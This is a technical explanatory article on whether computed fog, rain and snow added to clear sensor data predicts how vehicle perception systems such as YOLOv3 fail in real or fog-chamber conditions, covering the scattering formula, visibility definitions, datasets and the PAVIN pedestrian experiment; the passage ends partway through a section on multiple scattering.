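# Whether Synthetic Fog, Rain and Snow Predict Real Perception Failures

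## What synthetic weather is and how its predictions are checked

Synthetic weather is fog, rain or snow that software adds to sensor data recorded in clear conditions. The data can be camera images or point clouds from LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Developers of automated vehicles use synthetic weather to test perception, the part of a driving system that finds cars, pedestrians and the road surface. The method is cheap because software can make any number of foggy versions of one clear image, and the boxes that annotators drew around pedestrians in the original remain correct in every version.

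Real bad weather is much harder to collect. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, cite figures that put thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America; even in foggy regions, fog with visibility below 50 m occurs at most 15 times a year. Bad-weather data is also hard to label. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for adding computed fog, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m, to KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings from Germany.

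Suppose a detector misses 30 of every 100 pedestrians in synthetic fog. That figure measures how the detector performed on images altered by software. A safety engineer would like to apply it to a real foggy road rather than wait for fog to test in. Whether the figure carries over depends on how the software altered the images and on what "carries over" means, which is not obvious.

### The scattering model

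The most widely used way of computing fog in a camera image, as Xie, Wei and colleagues note in *SynFog* (2024), is a single formula, the scattering model. It is also called Koschmieder's model, after the meteorologist who published the law behind it in 1924:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

The software applies this to each pixel. J is the pixel's colour in the clear image and I is its colour in the foggy one. The distance d is measured in metres from the camera to the object the pixel shows, so the software needs a depth map as well as a picture. β is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which fog removes light from a beam. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's own light that reaches the camera. A is the airlight, the daylight that droplets scatter towards the camera, which gives fog its brightness and colour.

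The object's light therefore fades while airlight is added. A pixel on the car's bonnet has t close to 1 and hardly changes, while a pixel on a distant hedge has t close to 0 and ends up close to A. The second half of the formula, the airlight term, causes most of the loss of contrast. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, describes airlight as the main limit on how far away anyone can see a dark object by day, because it brightens the object until it matches the sky behind it.

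Nobody reports β on the weather forecast. Weather services report visibility, and the standard instrumental measure is the meteorological optical range, or MOR: the distance over which fog cuts a light beam to 5% of its strength. The visibility sensors at Britain's automatic stations measure this quantity, as the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains. The link between MOR and β takes three lines. A beam of strength F₀ that travels a distance x through fog arrives with strength

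F = F₀·exp(−β·x).

At x = MOR the surviving fraction F/F₀ is 0.05 by definition, so

0.05 = exp(−β·MOR), and therefore MOR = −ln(0.05)/β = 2.996/β ≈ 3/β.

The conventional 5% figure comes from WMO's assumption that an observer can only just recognise a black object against the horizon when its contrast has fallen to 0.05. Under Koschmieder's law, contrast falls at the same exponential rate as the beam, so MOR is roughly the distance at which a person loses sight of something dark. The law assumes even illumination along the whole line of sight, and an overcast field comes closer to this than a street with headlamps.

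Xie and colleagues use the conversion to set the fog in their dataset, where coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre give visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m.

Take the thickest of those, and put a car 50 m ahead. With MOR at 150 m, β is 0.020 and β·d is almost exactly 1, so t = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. About 37% of the car's direct light gets through. Airlight makes up the other 63% of the mix. (A shortcut: 50 m is a third of the MOR, so t is the cube root of 0.05.)

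Fog software might instead use an older definition of visibility, based on the contrast threshold of 2% that Koschmieder proposed, rather than 5%. Visibility is then 3.912/β, so 150 m gives β = 0.026, and only 27% of the car's light remains. Under the modern definition, this fog has a MOR of 115 m. At 100 m, 14% of the light remains with the 5% threshold and 7% with the 2% threshold, so the change of definition alone removes about half the remaining light from a pedestrian at that distance. The two definitions are easy to confuse. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, an entry in the dictionary of the international lighthouse authorities' association, calls the 2% version "meteorological range", which is one word short of "meteorological optical range", the 5% version. WMO lists other proposed thresholds, from 0.0077 to 0.2.

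### Matching the severity

Severity matching means setting synthetic weather to the same measured strength as the real weather it stands in for. Without it, a comparison of errors means little. Thin synthetic fog will seem too mild beside thick real fog, and people will blame the formula when only the setting was wrong. When the strengths match, synthetic weather that causes more error than real weather is said to over-predict, and synthetic weather that causes less is said to under-predict.

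For fog, the obvious thing to match is MOR, but some developers set the strength by convention instead. *D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2024), which presents a detector for bad weather, fixes the airlight at 0.5 in its training images and draws β at random between 0.07 and 0.12. The images come from VOC, a general collection of photographs with no measured distances, so these values of β can't be firmly converted into visibility. If the distances were in metres, the MOR would be about 25 to 43 m, which is fog thick enough to be rare on any road.

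Other kinds of synthetic weather have no setting in physical units. The fog, frost and snow in Common Corruptions, a standard set of 15 image degradations, come in five numbered strengths. *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) uses a generative image model to repaint clear street scenes as snowy, rainy or foggy, and the resulting images have no known MOR. In its tests, "sunny" edits reduced segmentation models' performance more than foggy ones did. This could reflect a real weakness of the models in strong light, or it could just as easily come from the repainting. It is hard to tell which, because the severity of the edits was not measured.

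The choice of synthetic fog can strongly affect test results. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) tests how well a search-and-rescue drone's software reads a person's signal (left, right or neutral) at distances of 1 to 10 m, in a simulator with two kinds of fog. One is uniform fog computed from the scattering formula and set by visibility. The other consists of dense, patchy, drifting particles that hide the person from about 5–10 m onwards. From colour images, the software got 43% of directions right in formula fog with 10 m visibility, 11% with 5 m visibility, and 28% in particle fog. From the depth camera, it got 55%, 27% and 36%.

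The particle fog corresponds to a formula setting about midway between 5 and 10 m according to the colour camera, but nearer 5 m according to the depth camera. Even if both cameras gave the same setting, a tester who picks the visibility at which the scores agree has assumed what the test was supposed to find out. The fog's strength must come from a measurement of the weather made without reference to the detector.

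A fixed visibility meter samples a short stretch of air, and according to WMO, converting its reading to meteorological optical range (MOR) assumes the same extinction everywhere. But real fog on roads drifts and thins, and Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather occurred only locally and changed very quickly. According to the WMO guide, the relationship between transmission and MOR holds for fog droplets but requires more care in rain or snow. Researchers usually measure rain by its rate in millimetres per hour, but there is no equally settled measure for snow. LiDAR adds another difficulty because droplets can send a laser pulse back early as well as weaken it.

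### Four meanings of a correct prediction

Most published comparisons use one of two scores, and neither is a share of pedestrians missed.

An object detector draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps an annotator's box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, the detector finds more of the objects, but more of its boxes are wrong. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this value across object classes. It ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 does not mean that the detector misses 30% of objects.

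The other score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is used for semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class such as road, sky or car. For each class, the tester counts the pixels that both the model and the annotator gave that class, and divides by the pixels that either of them gave it. If the annotator marks 100 pixels as car, the model marks 100, and 80 of them coincide, the ratio is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes.

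With either score, or with a plain count of misses, "the synthetic test predicted the real failure" can mean four different things:

- The error reaches the same level in synthetic and in real weather.
- The error grows by the same amount from clear weather to bad.
- Models come out in the same order.
- The same individual objects go missing.

A test can pass one of these and fail another. Here are invented numbers for two detectors, as pedestrians missed out of 100:

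| | Clear test images | Same images with synthetic fog | Real road, clear day | Same road in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector K | 10 | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Detector L | 14 | 33 | 21 | 29 |

The synthetic test came close to the number of misses in real fog, giving 30 for K against a real 31, and 33 for L against a real 29. But it overestimated the misses that fog adds by a factor of two to three. Synthetic fog added 20 for K and 19 for L, while real fog added 6 and 8. The totals were close only because the test also started from easier scenes. Both detectors already struggled on the real road in clear weather, perhaps because its pedestrians stand farther away. The test also ranked the detectors wrongly, since K missed fewer in synthetic fog and L missed fewer in real fog.

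A synthetic test can also get the number of misses wrong but the ranking right. Suppose synthetic fog makes K miss 60 and L miss 70, while real fog of the same MOR makes them miss 20 and 25. The test is useless as a forecast of danger, but it correctly ranks K above L, which may be enough for a company choosing between two suppliers. A test can also predict the increase in misses but not the total. If K goes from 25 misses to 45 on the real road, the increase of 20 matches the synthetic test exactly, but the total is off by 15.

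The last meaning is the most demanding. Suppose K misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in synthetic fog and 30 of the same 100 in real fog, but only 9 people are on both lists. That is the overlap expected by chance, because 30% of 30 is 9. The synthetic fog might have hidden the most distant people, while the real fog, with headlamp glare, also hid several nearby. A team that responded to the synthetic result by fitting a longer-range sensor would be fixing the wrong problem. This check requires the same people to stand in the same places in both versions, which is rare outside a laboratory.

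None of the four claims is about training. Xie and colleagues report that models trained on their rendered fog do better on real foggy images than models trained on other synthetic fog. But synthetic weather that improves a model in training may still be unsuitable for testing, which requires it to get the sizes of failures right, or at least their order.

### Real fog on roads

The comparison needs real recordings, and the ones that exist differ most in how well anybody knew the strength of the weather.

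Bijelic and colleagues published a dataset usually called Seeing Through Fog (STF), or DENSE after the European project behind it. They collected it over more than 10,000 km of driving in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried cameras, LiDAR and radar, among other sensors. Annotators marked about 100,000 objects. The road part has about 5,500 labelled frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain.

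Bijelic and colleagues had annotators grade fog by eye, as light when visibility fell below 1 km and dense when it fell below 100 m. The car's weather station recorded temperature, wind speed and humidity, but not visibility. If the annotators' estimates are taken as MOR, "light fog" covers a wide range of conditions, letting through 86% of the direct light from a car 50 m away when visibility is 1 km but only 22% when it is 100 m. Anyone matching synthetic fog to this label has to pick a value within that range, and the choice can determine whether the synthetic fog appears to over-predict or under-predict real failures. The labels also differ between datasets. Xie and colleagues, following a Chinese national standard, call fog with 150 m visibility "dense", which Bijelic and colleagues would class as light.

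A confounder is anything other than the weather that differs between the clear and the adverse recordings and also changes the error. One confounder in STF is the mix of objects. Bijelic and colleagues list 36,382 pedestrians and 47,967 cars in the whole dataset, or about three pedestrians for every four cars. In dense fog they list 700 pedestrians and 1,841 cars, which is half as many pedestrians per car. Perhaps fewer people walk in fog, or the fog was outside the towns. The dense fog recordings also contain only 47 cyclists, too few for a stable score. Because the mix differs, a score that pools all objects would shift between the clear and the foggy frames even if the fog had no effect on any sensor.

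A less obvious problem is that real and synthetic fog are labeled differently. Annotators can only box what a sensor shows. In STF, they worked from LiDAR and radar points together, then added objects they could see in the camera images. A pedestrian hidden from all three sensors got no box, so a detector that misses that pedestrian isn't penalized. Synthetic fog keeps the clear image's labels, including those of people it hides completely. The same detector will therefore tend to show more misses in synthetic fog, for a reason unrelated to how the fog looks.

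### The same streets in clear weather

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, deals with some of this. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, in *ACDC* (2021), recorded 4,006 images in Switzerland, split evenly among fog, night, rain and snow, and drove the same routes again in normal conditions. Each adverse image is paired with one of the same place in normal conditions. An algorithm matched the images from their GPS tracks, minimising the distance between matched points. It could not step backwards along the route, which prevents a street the car passed twice from being paired with the wrong pass. The dataset's only indication of severity is the name of the condition. It remains a common test set, and *ICM* (2026), on adapting models to bad weather, still relies on it.

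For a long time the partners were of limited use because they had no labels. A tester could score a model in the fog but not on the clear view of the same street, and so could not measure how much real fog lowered the score. *BTSeg* (2023) worked around this by using the output of a segmentation model as labels for the clear views. That model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street images. Such labels are fine for training, but using them to measure errors is circular because they include the segmentation model's own mistakes.

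According to the current version of *ACDC*, 1,503 of the normal-condition images are now annotated, bringing the total to 5,509 annotated images out of 8,012. For more than a third of the pairs, anyone can therefore run a model on both views and measure the drop in mIoU. The views match only approximately and were recorded at different times, so buildings and kerbs correspond but cars and pedestrians do not. This means the pairs can't be used to test whether a model misses a pedestrian in the adverse view that it detected in the normal one.

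Without the pairing, researchers had to compare scores across different datasets. DeepLabv2, a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, reaches 65.1% mIoU on that dataset's own clear images and 33.5% on the fog images in ACDC. The difference of nearly 32 points does not isolate the effect of fog, because the camera, the season and the particular streets also differ. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that geography does not explain the difference, since both datasets come from central Europe, and that seems fair for the general look of the towns. A synthetic test that lowered DeepLabv2's score by 15 points might badly underestimate the effect of real fog or might be about right, and the comparison with Cityscapes cannot show which.

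ACDC also shows that models rank differently in different real conditions, so a synthetic test has no single ranking to reproduce. Among five models trained only on clear Cityscapes images, DeepLabv2 comes last in fog, third in snow and first at night. In fog, its mIoU is 13 points below RefineNet's, largely because it labels sky and buildings so badly (31% and 27%, against RefineNet's 94% and 70%). Yet DeepLabv2 does better on riders, 41% to 19%, and on bicycles, 29% to 16%. Ranking models by mIoU, even in real fog, is therefore a doubtful guide for a vehicle that has to avoid cyclists.

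ACDC's labels are closer to those of synthetic data than STF's are, because they include some of what the weather hid. ACDC's annotators could consult the paired clear image and the original video to decide what an obscure patch of a foggy image contained, and so they labelled about half of the 15% of pixels they had first left as ambiguous.

### Fog with a measured visibility

A fog chamber provides a measurement of the fog's density, which both road datasets lack. The most relevant chamber here is in Clermont-Ferrand and belongs to Cerema, a French public research body. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes it as 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high. It is filled with artificial water fog while an instrument measures the visibility in real time. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) identifies the instrument as a transmissometer,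 which measures the fraction T of a light beam that remains after a known path x. The definition of MOR then gives MOR = x·ln(0.05)/ln(T). If 37% of the beam remains after 10 m, the MOR is 30 m.

The operators can also choose the droplet size. Droplets with a mean diameter of 2 µm imitate radiation fog, and those with a mean diameter of 6 µm imitate advection fog. The scattering formula describes fog only by β, so the two kinds produce identical synthetic images when the airlight and MOR are the same. A tester can use the chamber to check whether they also cause the same errors.

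For STF's second part, Bijelic and colleagues staged six scenes in a chamber of this kind, with pedestrians, a cyclist and a car. They used eight kinds of lighting and fog with visibility of about 30, 40 and 50 m, and labelled 1,500 frames. A related benchmark for depth estimation uses finer steps, with 17 visibilities from 20 to 100 m at 5 m intervals, according to Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*. The fog can change while the scene stays fixed, so season, traffic and camera stay the same and a tester can examine individual objects. Cerema has used its chamber to make this kind of comparison for pedestrians in real and computed fog.

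Bijelic and colleagues also used chamber measurements to check the scattering formula itself. They photographed flat targets that reflect 5%, 50% and 90% of the light at increasing distances, with only the car's high beams on, and fitted the formula to the measured brightness. It fitted well beyond 9 m, where the headlamps lit the targets fully. The beam pattern caused a peak at about 8 m. This is good evidence that the formula gets the brightness of a plain surface right. It doesn't show how a detector will respond, because a detector uses edges and texture across a whole figure, not average brightness.

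Nothing in the chamber can stand more than 30 m away, so the operators have to thicken the fog to make an object hard to see. In the formula, transmission depends only on the ratio of distance to MOR, so the camera receives 22% of the direct light from a pedestrian at 20 m in fog with 40 m visibility, and the same share from one at 75 m when visibility is 150 m. But the nearer pedestrian is almost four times as tall in the image and covers about 14 times as many pixels, so a detector may well find that pedestrian and miss the farther one. A miss rate from the chamber therefore applies to near pedestrians in very thick fog, and applying it to the thinner fog that drivers meet more often requires a further argument about the effect of size.

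## Pedestrian detection in chamber fog and computed fog

In October 2022, Cerema filmed people walking through its PAVIN chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, in clear air and in fog. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, used the scattering model to add fog to the clear-air films, then ran one pedestrian detector on the images with chamber fog and those with computed fog. The street scene, camera and pedestrians were the same in both sets of images.

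### How the experiment worked

The team set up the greenhouse end of the chamber as a street, with a parked Renault, trees, road signs, a crossing and a picnic table. Each pedestrian twice walked a set route of about a minute, so that the camera recorded them from the front, back and side. The camera was a stereo pair, so it also supplied the distances for the formula.

The operators aimed for a "medium" fog with a MOR of 23 m and a "dense" fog with a MOR of 10 m. Two stretches of the route crossed the camera's view, about 9.5 m and 18 m away from it. In the medium fog, 29% of the direct light from a pedestrian on the nearer stretch reaches the camera, compared with 10% from the farther one. In the dense fog, the shares are 6% and 0.5%.

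Of the 100 pedestrians, 42 carried nothing that changed their outline, 25 carried something small such as a backpack, and 33 carried something large such as a cardboard box, a snowboard or an open umbrella. They are perhaps better described as 100 outfits than as 100 different people, since a later report on the same films mentions wigs worn to raise the number of women.

Segonne and Duthon made two versions of the computed medium fog. One used the target visibility of 23 m for every image. The other used the visibility that the chamber's instrument recorded when the same pedestrian reached the same position in the real fog.

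The detector was YOLOv3, a popular model from 2018. Its score was average precision for the single class "person", leaving out boxes with a confidence below 0.3. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the annotator's box was at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5.

At the strict 0.7 threshold, the score depends on how well the box fits as well as whether the detector found the pedestrian. Annotators drew each box around the pedestrian and the carried object together, because a vehicle has to avoid both. If the detector boxes a woman but leaves out half of her umbrella, the overlap can fall below 0.7, and she counts as missed. In clear air, pedestrians with large objects scored 0.48 at the 0.7 threshold but 0.83 at 0.5, so many of the errors at 0.7 were badly fitting boxes around people the detector had found.

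### A gap of 10% in the score

These are the scores at the 0.7 threshold in clear air and medium fog:

| Carried object | Clear air | Chamber fog | Computed fog, recorded visibility | Computed fog, fixed 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Large | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| All pedestrians | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Computed fog over-predicted the errors in every group and in both versions. Segonne and Duthon report a disagreement of less than 10% between real and simulated data, but when the computed fog follows the recorded visibility, their figures are 10.7% for all pedestrians and 13.1% for those with small objects.

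That percentage compares two foggy scores, and it makes the gap look small because most of each score has nothing to do with fog. Measuring the effect of fog means starting from the score in clear air. Chamber fog lowered the overall score by 0.09, from 0.65 to 0.56, and computed fog lowered it by 0.15. The formula therefore overstated the effect of fog by about two-thirds. Because the scores have only two decimals, that figure could be anything from 50% to almost 90%. If the visibility is fixed at 23 m, the overstatement is slightly more than half. For pedestrians with small objects, the formula doubled the effect, from 0.08 in chamber fog to 0.16 in computed fog.

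Computed fog put the three groups of pedestrians in the same order as chamber fog. Because the experiment used only one detector, it can't show whether computed fog would also rank detectors correctly. Segonne and Duthon did not report whether the same people went undetected in both fogs. Their films would allow a rough check, because every pedestrian walked the same route in each condition.

Some of the gap may come from the labels. Annotators labelled the chamber fog from the foggy images, and labelled about 5% fewer images than in clear air. This may be because the walks were shorter. But if annotators skipped pedestrians they could barely see, the chamber score is too high. At worst, the detector would have missed all of those pedestrians, and including them would lower the score from 0.56 to about 0.53, halving the gap.

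In the dense fog, the chamber score fell to 0.08, and Segonne and Duthon dropped that condition from the comparison. Pedestrians disappeared from the camera's view about halfway down the scene. Annotators could still label them because a thermal camera filmed the same walks.

### The chamber's own uncertainty

Fog in a chamber doesn't hold perfectly still. During the medium-fog runs, the visibility wandered between 19 and 26 m and averaged just under 22 m. Segonne and Duthon partly blame hot, sunny weather outside. They sorted the images by recorded visibility and scored each group:

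| Recorded visibility | Score in chamber fog |
|---|---|
| 19–21 m | 0.50 |
| 22 m | 0.54 |
| 23 m | 0.59 |
| 24–26 m | 0.64 |

The range of 0.14 is more than twice the gap between chamber fog and computed fog. On this scale, computed fog set to a visibility of 23 m scored about the same as chamber fog at 20 or 21 m, so a visibility error of 2 or 3 m could explain the whole gap.

The scale looks too steep, though. Fog with a visibility of 24–26 m scored 0.64, against 0.65 with no fog, so nearly all the harm would have to occur between 25 and 20 m. The detector may have a threshold there, but it seems more likely that the groups also differ in something else, such as who was walking when the fog thinned. The computed fog supports this explanation, because both versions use the same clear films and so show the same pedestrians. Switching from a fixed 23 m to the recorded values shortened visibility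 by about 1 m on average and lowered the score by only 0.01. At that rate, it would take an error of 5 or 6 m to explain the gap. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the estimate can't be more precise than "a few metres".

Matching the computed fog's visibility to the real fog in each image should have brought its score closer to the chamber score. Instead, the score was slightly further away than with visibility fixed at 23 m. Segonne and Duthon take this as a sign that fluctuations in visibility hardly matter. A simpler explanation is that the computed fog was a little too thin at 23 m, which hid part of the formula's error. If so, the image-by-image score of 0.50 is the better matched one.

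The choice of pedestrians adds a separate uncertainty. Segonne and Duthon drew random groups from their hundred, 100 times for each group size, and measured how much the score varied:

| Pedestrians in the group | Standard deviation in medium fog | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4% |

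Segonne and Duthon recommend at least 15 pedestrians, which keeps the deviation just below 10%, and about 25 if all of them carry large objects. The number of images matters much less, since one image per second gave practically the same score as all 19. Standard tests of emergency braking use a single certified dummy, and Segonne and Duthon argue that this calls the protocols into question.

With 15 pedestrians, the deviation is about as large as the gap between the two fogs. A laboratory that tested 15 people in chamber fog and a different 15 in computed fog could easily find no over-prediction, or twice as much. Using the same hundred people in both fogs avoids most of this problem, but if the trend in the table continues, testing a different hundred would still shift each score by about 0.02.

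### The airlight explanation

Even before running the detector, Segonne and Duthon noticed that the computed fog obscured the back of the scene more than chamber fog of the same visibility did. They suspect the cause is the airlight, which they had set to the average brightness of the brightest 10% of pixels in each image. In a greenhouse with its sides open to the sun, those pixels may well show openings and sunlit surfaces that are brighter than the light scattered by the fog.

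A small calculation shows why this matters. Take a pale patch with a brightness of 100 and a dark patch with a brightness of 24, both 10 m away in fog with a MOR of 23 m. About 27% of each patch's light gets through, so the difference between them shrinks from 76 to 21. The formula then adds 73% of the airlight to both patches. Contrast here is the difference divided by the brightness of the pale patch:

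| Airlight | Pale patch | Dark patch | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 43 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 173 | 152 | 0.12 |

The extinction coefficient is the same in every row. Brighter airlight doesn't change the difference of 21, but it raises the overall brightness, so the contrast falls. Two fogs with the same MOR can therefore hide a pedestrian to different degrees.

The follow-up came from PRISSMA, a French project on certifying automated vehicles that ran until April 2024. In *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues measured this kind of contrast at nine places in the scene. It averaged 0.76 in clear air, 0.30 in medium chamber fog and 0.11 in computed fog. An airlight that is too bright would have this effect. Piperno and colleagues recommend revisiting the airlight and fog density settings,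 but neither they nor Segonne and Duthon report rerunning the detector with a corrected airlight, so the diagnosis remains a plausible guess.

Their other results suggest that correcting the contrast may not be enough. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, built a virtual copy of the chamber street with 36 virtual pedestrians and simulated the fog there. It also played the virtual films, and the original chamber films, on a screen in front of a real camera. Piperno and colleagues scored YOLOv3 on all of these at the looser overlap threshold of 0.5:

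| Images | Score, clear | Score, medium fog | Score, dense fog | Contrast, medium fog | Contrast, dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Clear chamber films with computed fog | – | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Virtual street | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Virtual street, refilmed from a screen | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Chamber films, refilmed from a screen | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

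In dense fog, the virtual street had much less contrast than the chamber, yet the detector did better on it. The refilmed chamber footage had nearly the right contrast in both fogs, but the detector detected almost no pedestrians because the projection left some areas overexposed and others too dark. Piperno and colleagues conclude that contrast and detection scores are not correlated across these versions. A team could therefore match the contrast by adjusting the airlight and still get the number of misses wrong.

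The formula also looks less accurate at the looser threshold. Chamber fog now lowers the detector's score by only 0.04, from 0.93 to 0.89, while computed fog lowers it by 0.13, about three times as much. However, the chamber scores in this table are Segonne and Duthon's for pedestrians with small objects or none. For all hundred pedestrians, the scores are 0.90 in clear air and 0.85 in medium fog. If the computed-fog score covers all hundred, the formula overstates the fog's effect by a factor of two rather than three. Either way, the "10% gap" describes a larger error at this threshold than at 0.7.

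The virtual street came closer to the chamber result in medium fog, where the detector's score fell by 0.06 from its clear-weather level on that street. In dense fog, the score fell by 0.57 on the virtual street and 0.64 in the chamber, so the virtual street under-predicted the harm. The computed fog slightly over-predicted it, with a drop of 0.68, but the detector was close to total failure, which left little room for a larger error.

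### Newer detectors and thinner fog

All of these scores come from one camera in daylight and one detector, YOLOv3, which was already five years old when Segonne and Duthon published. They call their choice of detector arbitrary and suggest repeating the test with others.

Newer detectors may well respond differently. Fadl, Schön and colleagues, in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), tested two of them in another fog hall, CARISSMA in Ingolstadt, Germany, with a pedestrian dummy at distances of up to 50 m. With the dummy 10 m away and visibility of about 10 m, only about 5% of its direct light should have reached the camera. YOLO11x still detected it with a confidence of 0.83, and DETR, which has a different architecture, with 0.98. Confidence isn't a miss rate, so these figures can't be compared with those from PAVIN. But they suggest that newer detectors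 can find pedestrians in fog where YOLOv3 misses them. A detector that copes well with low contrast might also be less sensitive to a wrong airlight.

Visibility is also hard to measure in the Ingolstadt hall. The operators fill it with fog until visibility falls to about 8 m, then record while the fog clears. Layers of fog drift as they touch the cold floor and walls, and the meter samples only one spot, so Fadl and colleagues advise averaging its readings over at least 30 seconds. They didn't add computed fog to their clear images, but their dataset has most of what that would require, including stereo images, LiDAR distances and visibility readings.

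Other recent work in the PAVIN chamber has compared sensors rather than kinds of fog. For instance, *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation* (Mehra, 2025) shows a foggy scene in which a detector finds a person and a car with a short-wave infrared camera but misses both in visible light.

The density of the fog is a more serious limitation. Even the "medium" fog, at 23 m, is far thicker than most fog on roads. Piperno and colleagues found both settings poorly suited to testing a detector, because detection was too easy in medium fog and almost impossible in dense fog. They did not test the range in between, where a detector's score should fall fastest and an error in the formula would probably matter most.

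### How well chamber fog stands in for natural fog

The fog in the chamber is artificial too. Pumps force water through nozzles at 30 to 100 bar, whereas natural fog forms when water vapour condenses on particles in the air. Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020), in *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions*, checked how similar the two kinds of fog are. For each of 12,004 droplet size measurements from five campaigns in the chamber, they calculated the MOR that the droplets should produce and compared it with the transmissometer's reading. They discarded more than half of the measurements because the two values differed by more than a factor of two.

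The remaining data are fairly reassuring for radiation fog, which forms over land as the ground cools at night. Natural fogs recorded near Paris with the same instrument, mostly of this type or similar, fell within the range of the chamber fogs. But the chamber's droplets were smaller on average and far more numerous. The chamber's fog often has more than 1,000 droplets per cubic centimetre, which is rare in natural fog. Extinction depends on the droplets' total cross-section, so if their diameter is ten times smaller, it takes roughly a hundred times as many to produce the same visibility. Duthon and colleagues compare the chamber's fog to haze in polluted air, or even to cloud.

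The chamber fog lacked droplets larger than about 10 µm, which are typical of advection fog, the kind that forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, often at sea. Some descriptions of the chamber, including *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report* by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, call its larger droplet setting "advection fog", but Duthon and colleagues treat both settings as radiation fog. The two settings also become hard to tell apart in thick fog, especially below a MOR of about 30 m. Switching between them at 23 m would therefore be a weak test of whether droplet size affects a detector.

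Duthon and colleagues found no droplet measurements in the literature for natural fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) between 10 and 100 m, which includes both fogs in the pedestrian experiment. The visibility in these two fogs is known, but nobody could check whether their droplets resemble those in natural fog of the same visibility.

Lighting may matter more than droplets for an ordinary camera. On an open road by day, light reaches the fog from the whole sky. In PAVIN, half the hall is a greenhouse about 2 m high, which lets light in, and the other half is a closed tunnel. The airlight probably varies along the camera's line of sight, but the formula uses a single value. Some of the over-prediction could therefore be specific to the chamber, and the same formula might do better under an overcast sky.

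Night is harder still, because much of the airlight comes from the vehicle's own headlamps and changes with distance. Segonne and Duthon filmed every walk again with the greenhouse closed but left those films for later work, and the PRISSMA comparison also uses the daytime scene. *Use and development of the PAVIN fog and rain platform*, by Duthon, Bernardin and colleagues, reports tests of a commercial camera system in the chamber by day and by night. The visible-light cameras did worse in the dark, but the thermal cameras did not. These tests did not include computed fog.

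The same paper describes plans for a replacement hall, 50 m long and 6 m high, with more even lighting and better insulation to keep the fog steady. The extra length would allow tests in thinner fog. Fog with a MOR of 58 m weakens the light from a pedestrian 45 m from the camera as much as the fog in the 2022 experiment did for one at 18 m.

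## What the simple fog formula leaves out

Segonne and Duthon suspected that an overly bright airlight caused the over-prediction in their chamber experiment. A better setting could correct that. Other errors come from physics that the scattering model has no setting for, and some of these raise a detector's error while others lower it.

The gaps are easiest to see in the derivation of the airlight term, which Xie and colleagues set out. Take the narrow cone of air between one pixel of the camera and the object it shows, and cut the cone into thin slices. A slice at distance x scatters daylight towards the camera in proportion to β and to a constant k, which stands for the illumination. The fog in front of the slice lets through a fraction exp(−β·x) of that light. The slices grow with the square of the distance, but their light weakens by the same factor, so the two cancel. Adding up all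 the slices as far as an object at distance d gives

airlight = ∫₀ᵈ k·β·exp(−β·x) dx = k·(1 − exp(−β·d)),

which is the second half of the formula, with k as the airlight A.

The constant k is the same for every slice, so the formula assumes that fog under a bridge receives as much light as fog in the open or beside a street lamp. It also treats light that hits a droplet on its way to the camera as lost, although in real fog much of that light still reaches the camera.

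### Light that scatters more than once

Fog droplets scatter light mostly forwards. Simulators describe this with a parameter g, the average cosine of the angle by which light turns. It is 0 when light scatters equally in all directions and 1 when all of it continues straight ahead. Xie and colleagues use 0.87 for fog. With their scattering function, about 40% of the scattered light turns by less than 10° and about 80% by less than 30°.

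Light from a pedestrian's coat can hit a droplet and still reach the camera from a slightly wrong direction, creating blur around the coat. According to *Monte Carlo simulation of light scattering in the atmosphere* (2013), blur occurs especially over long distances and at optical depths above 1. Optical depth is β·d, the average number of times a ray would hit a droplet on a straight path. In PAVIN's medium fog, pedestrians on the farther stretch were at an optical depth of about 2.3.

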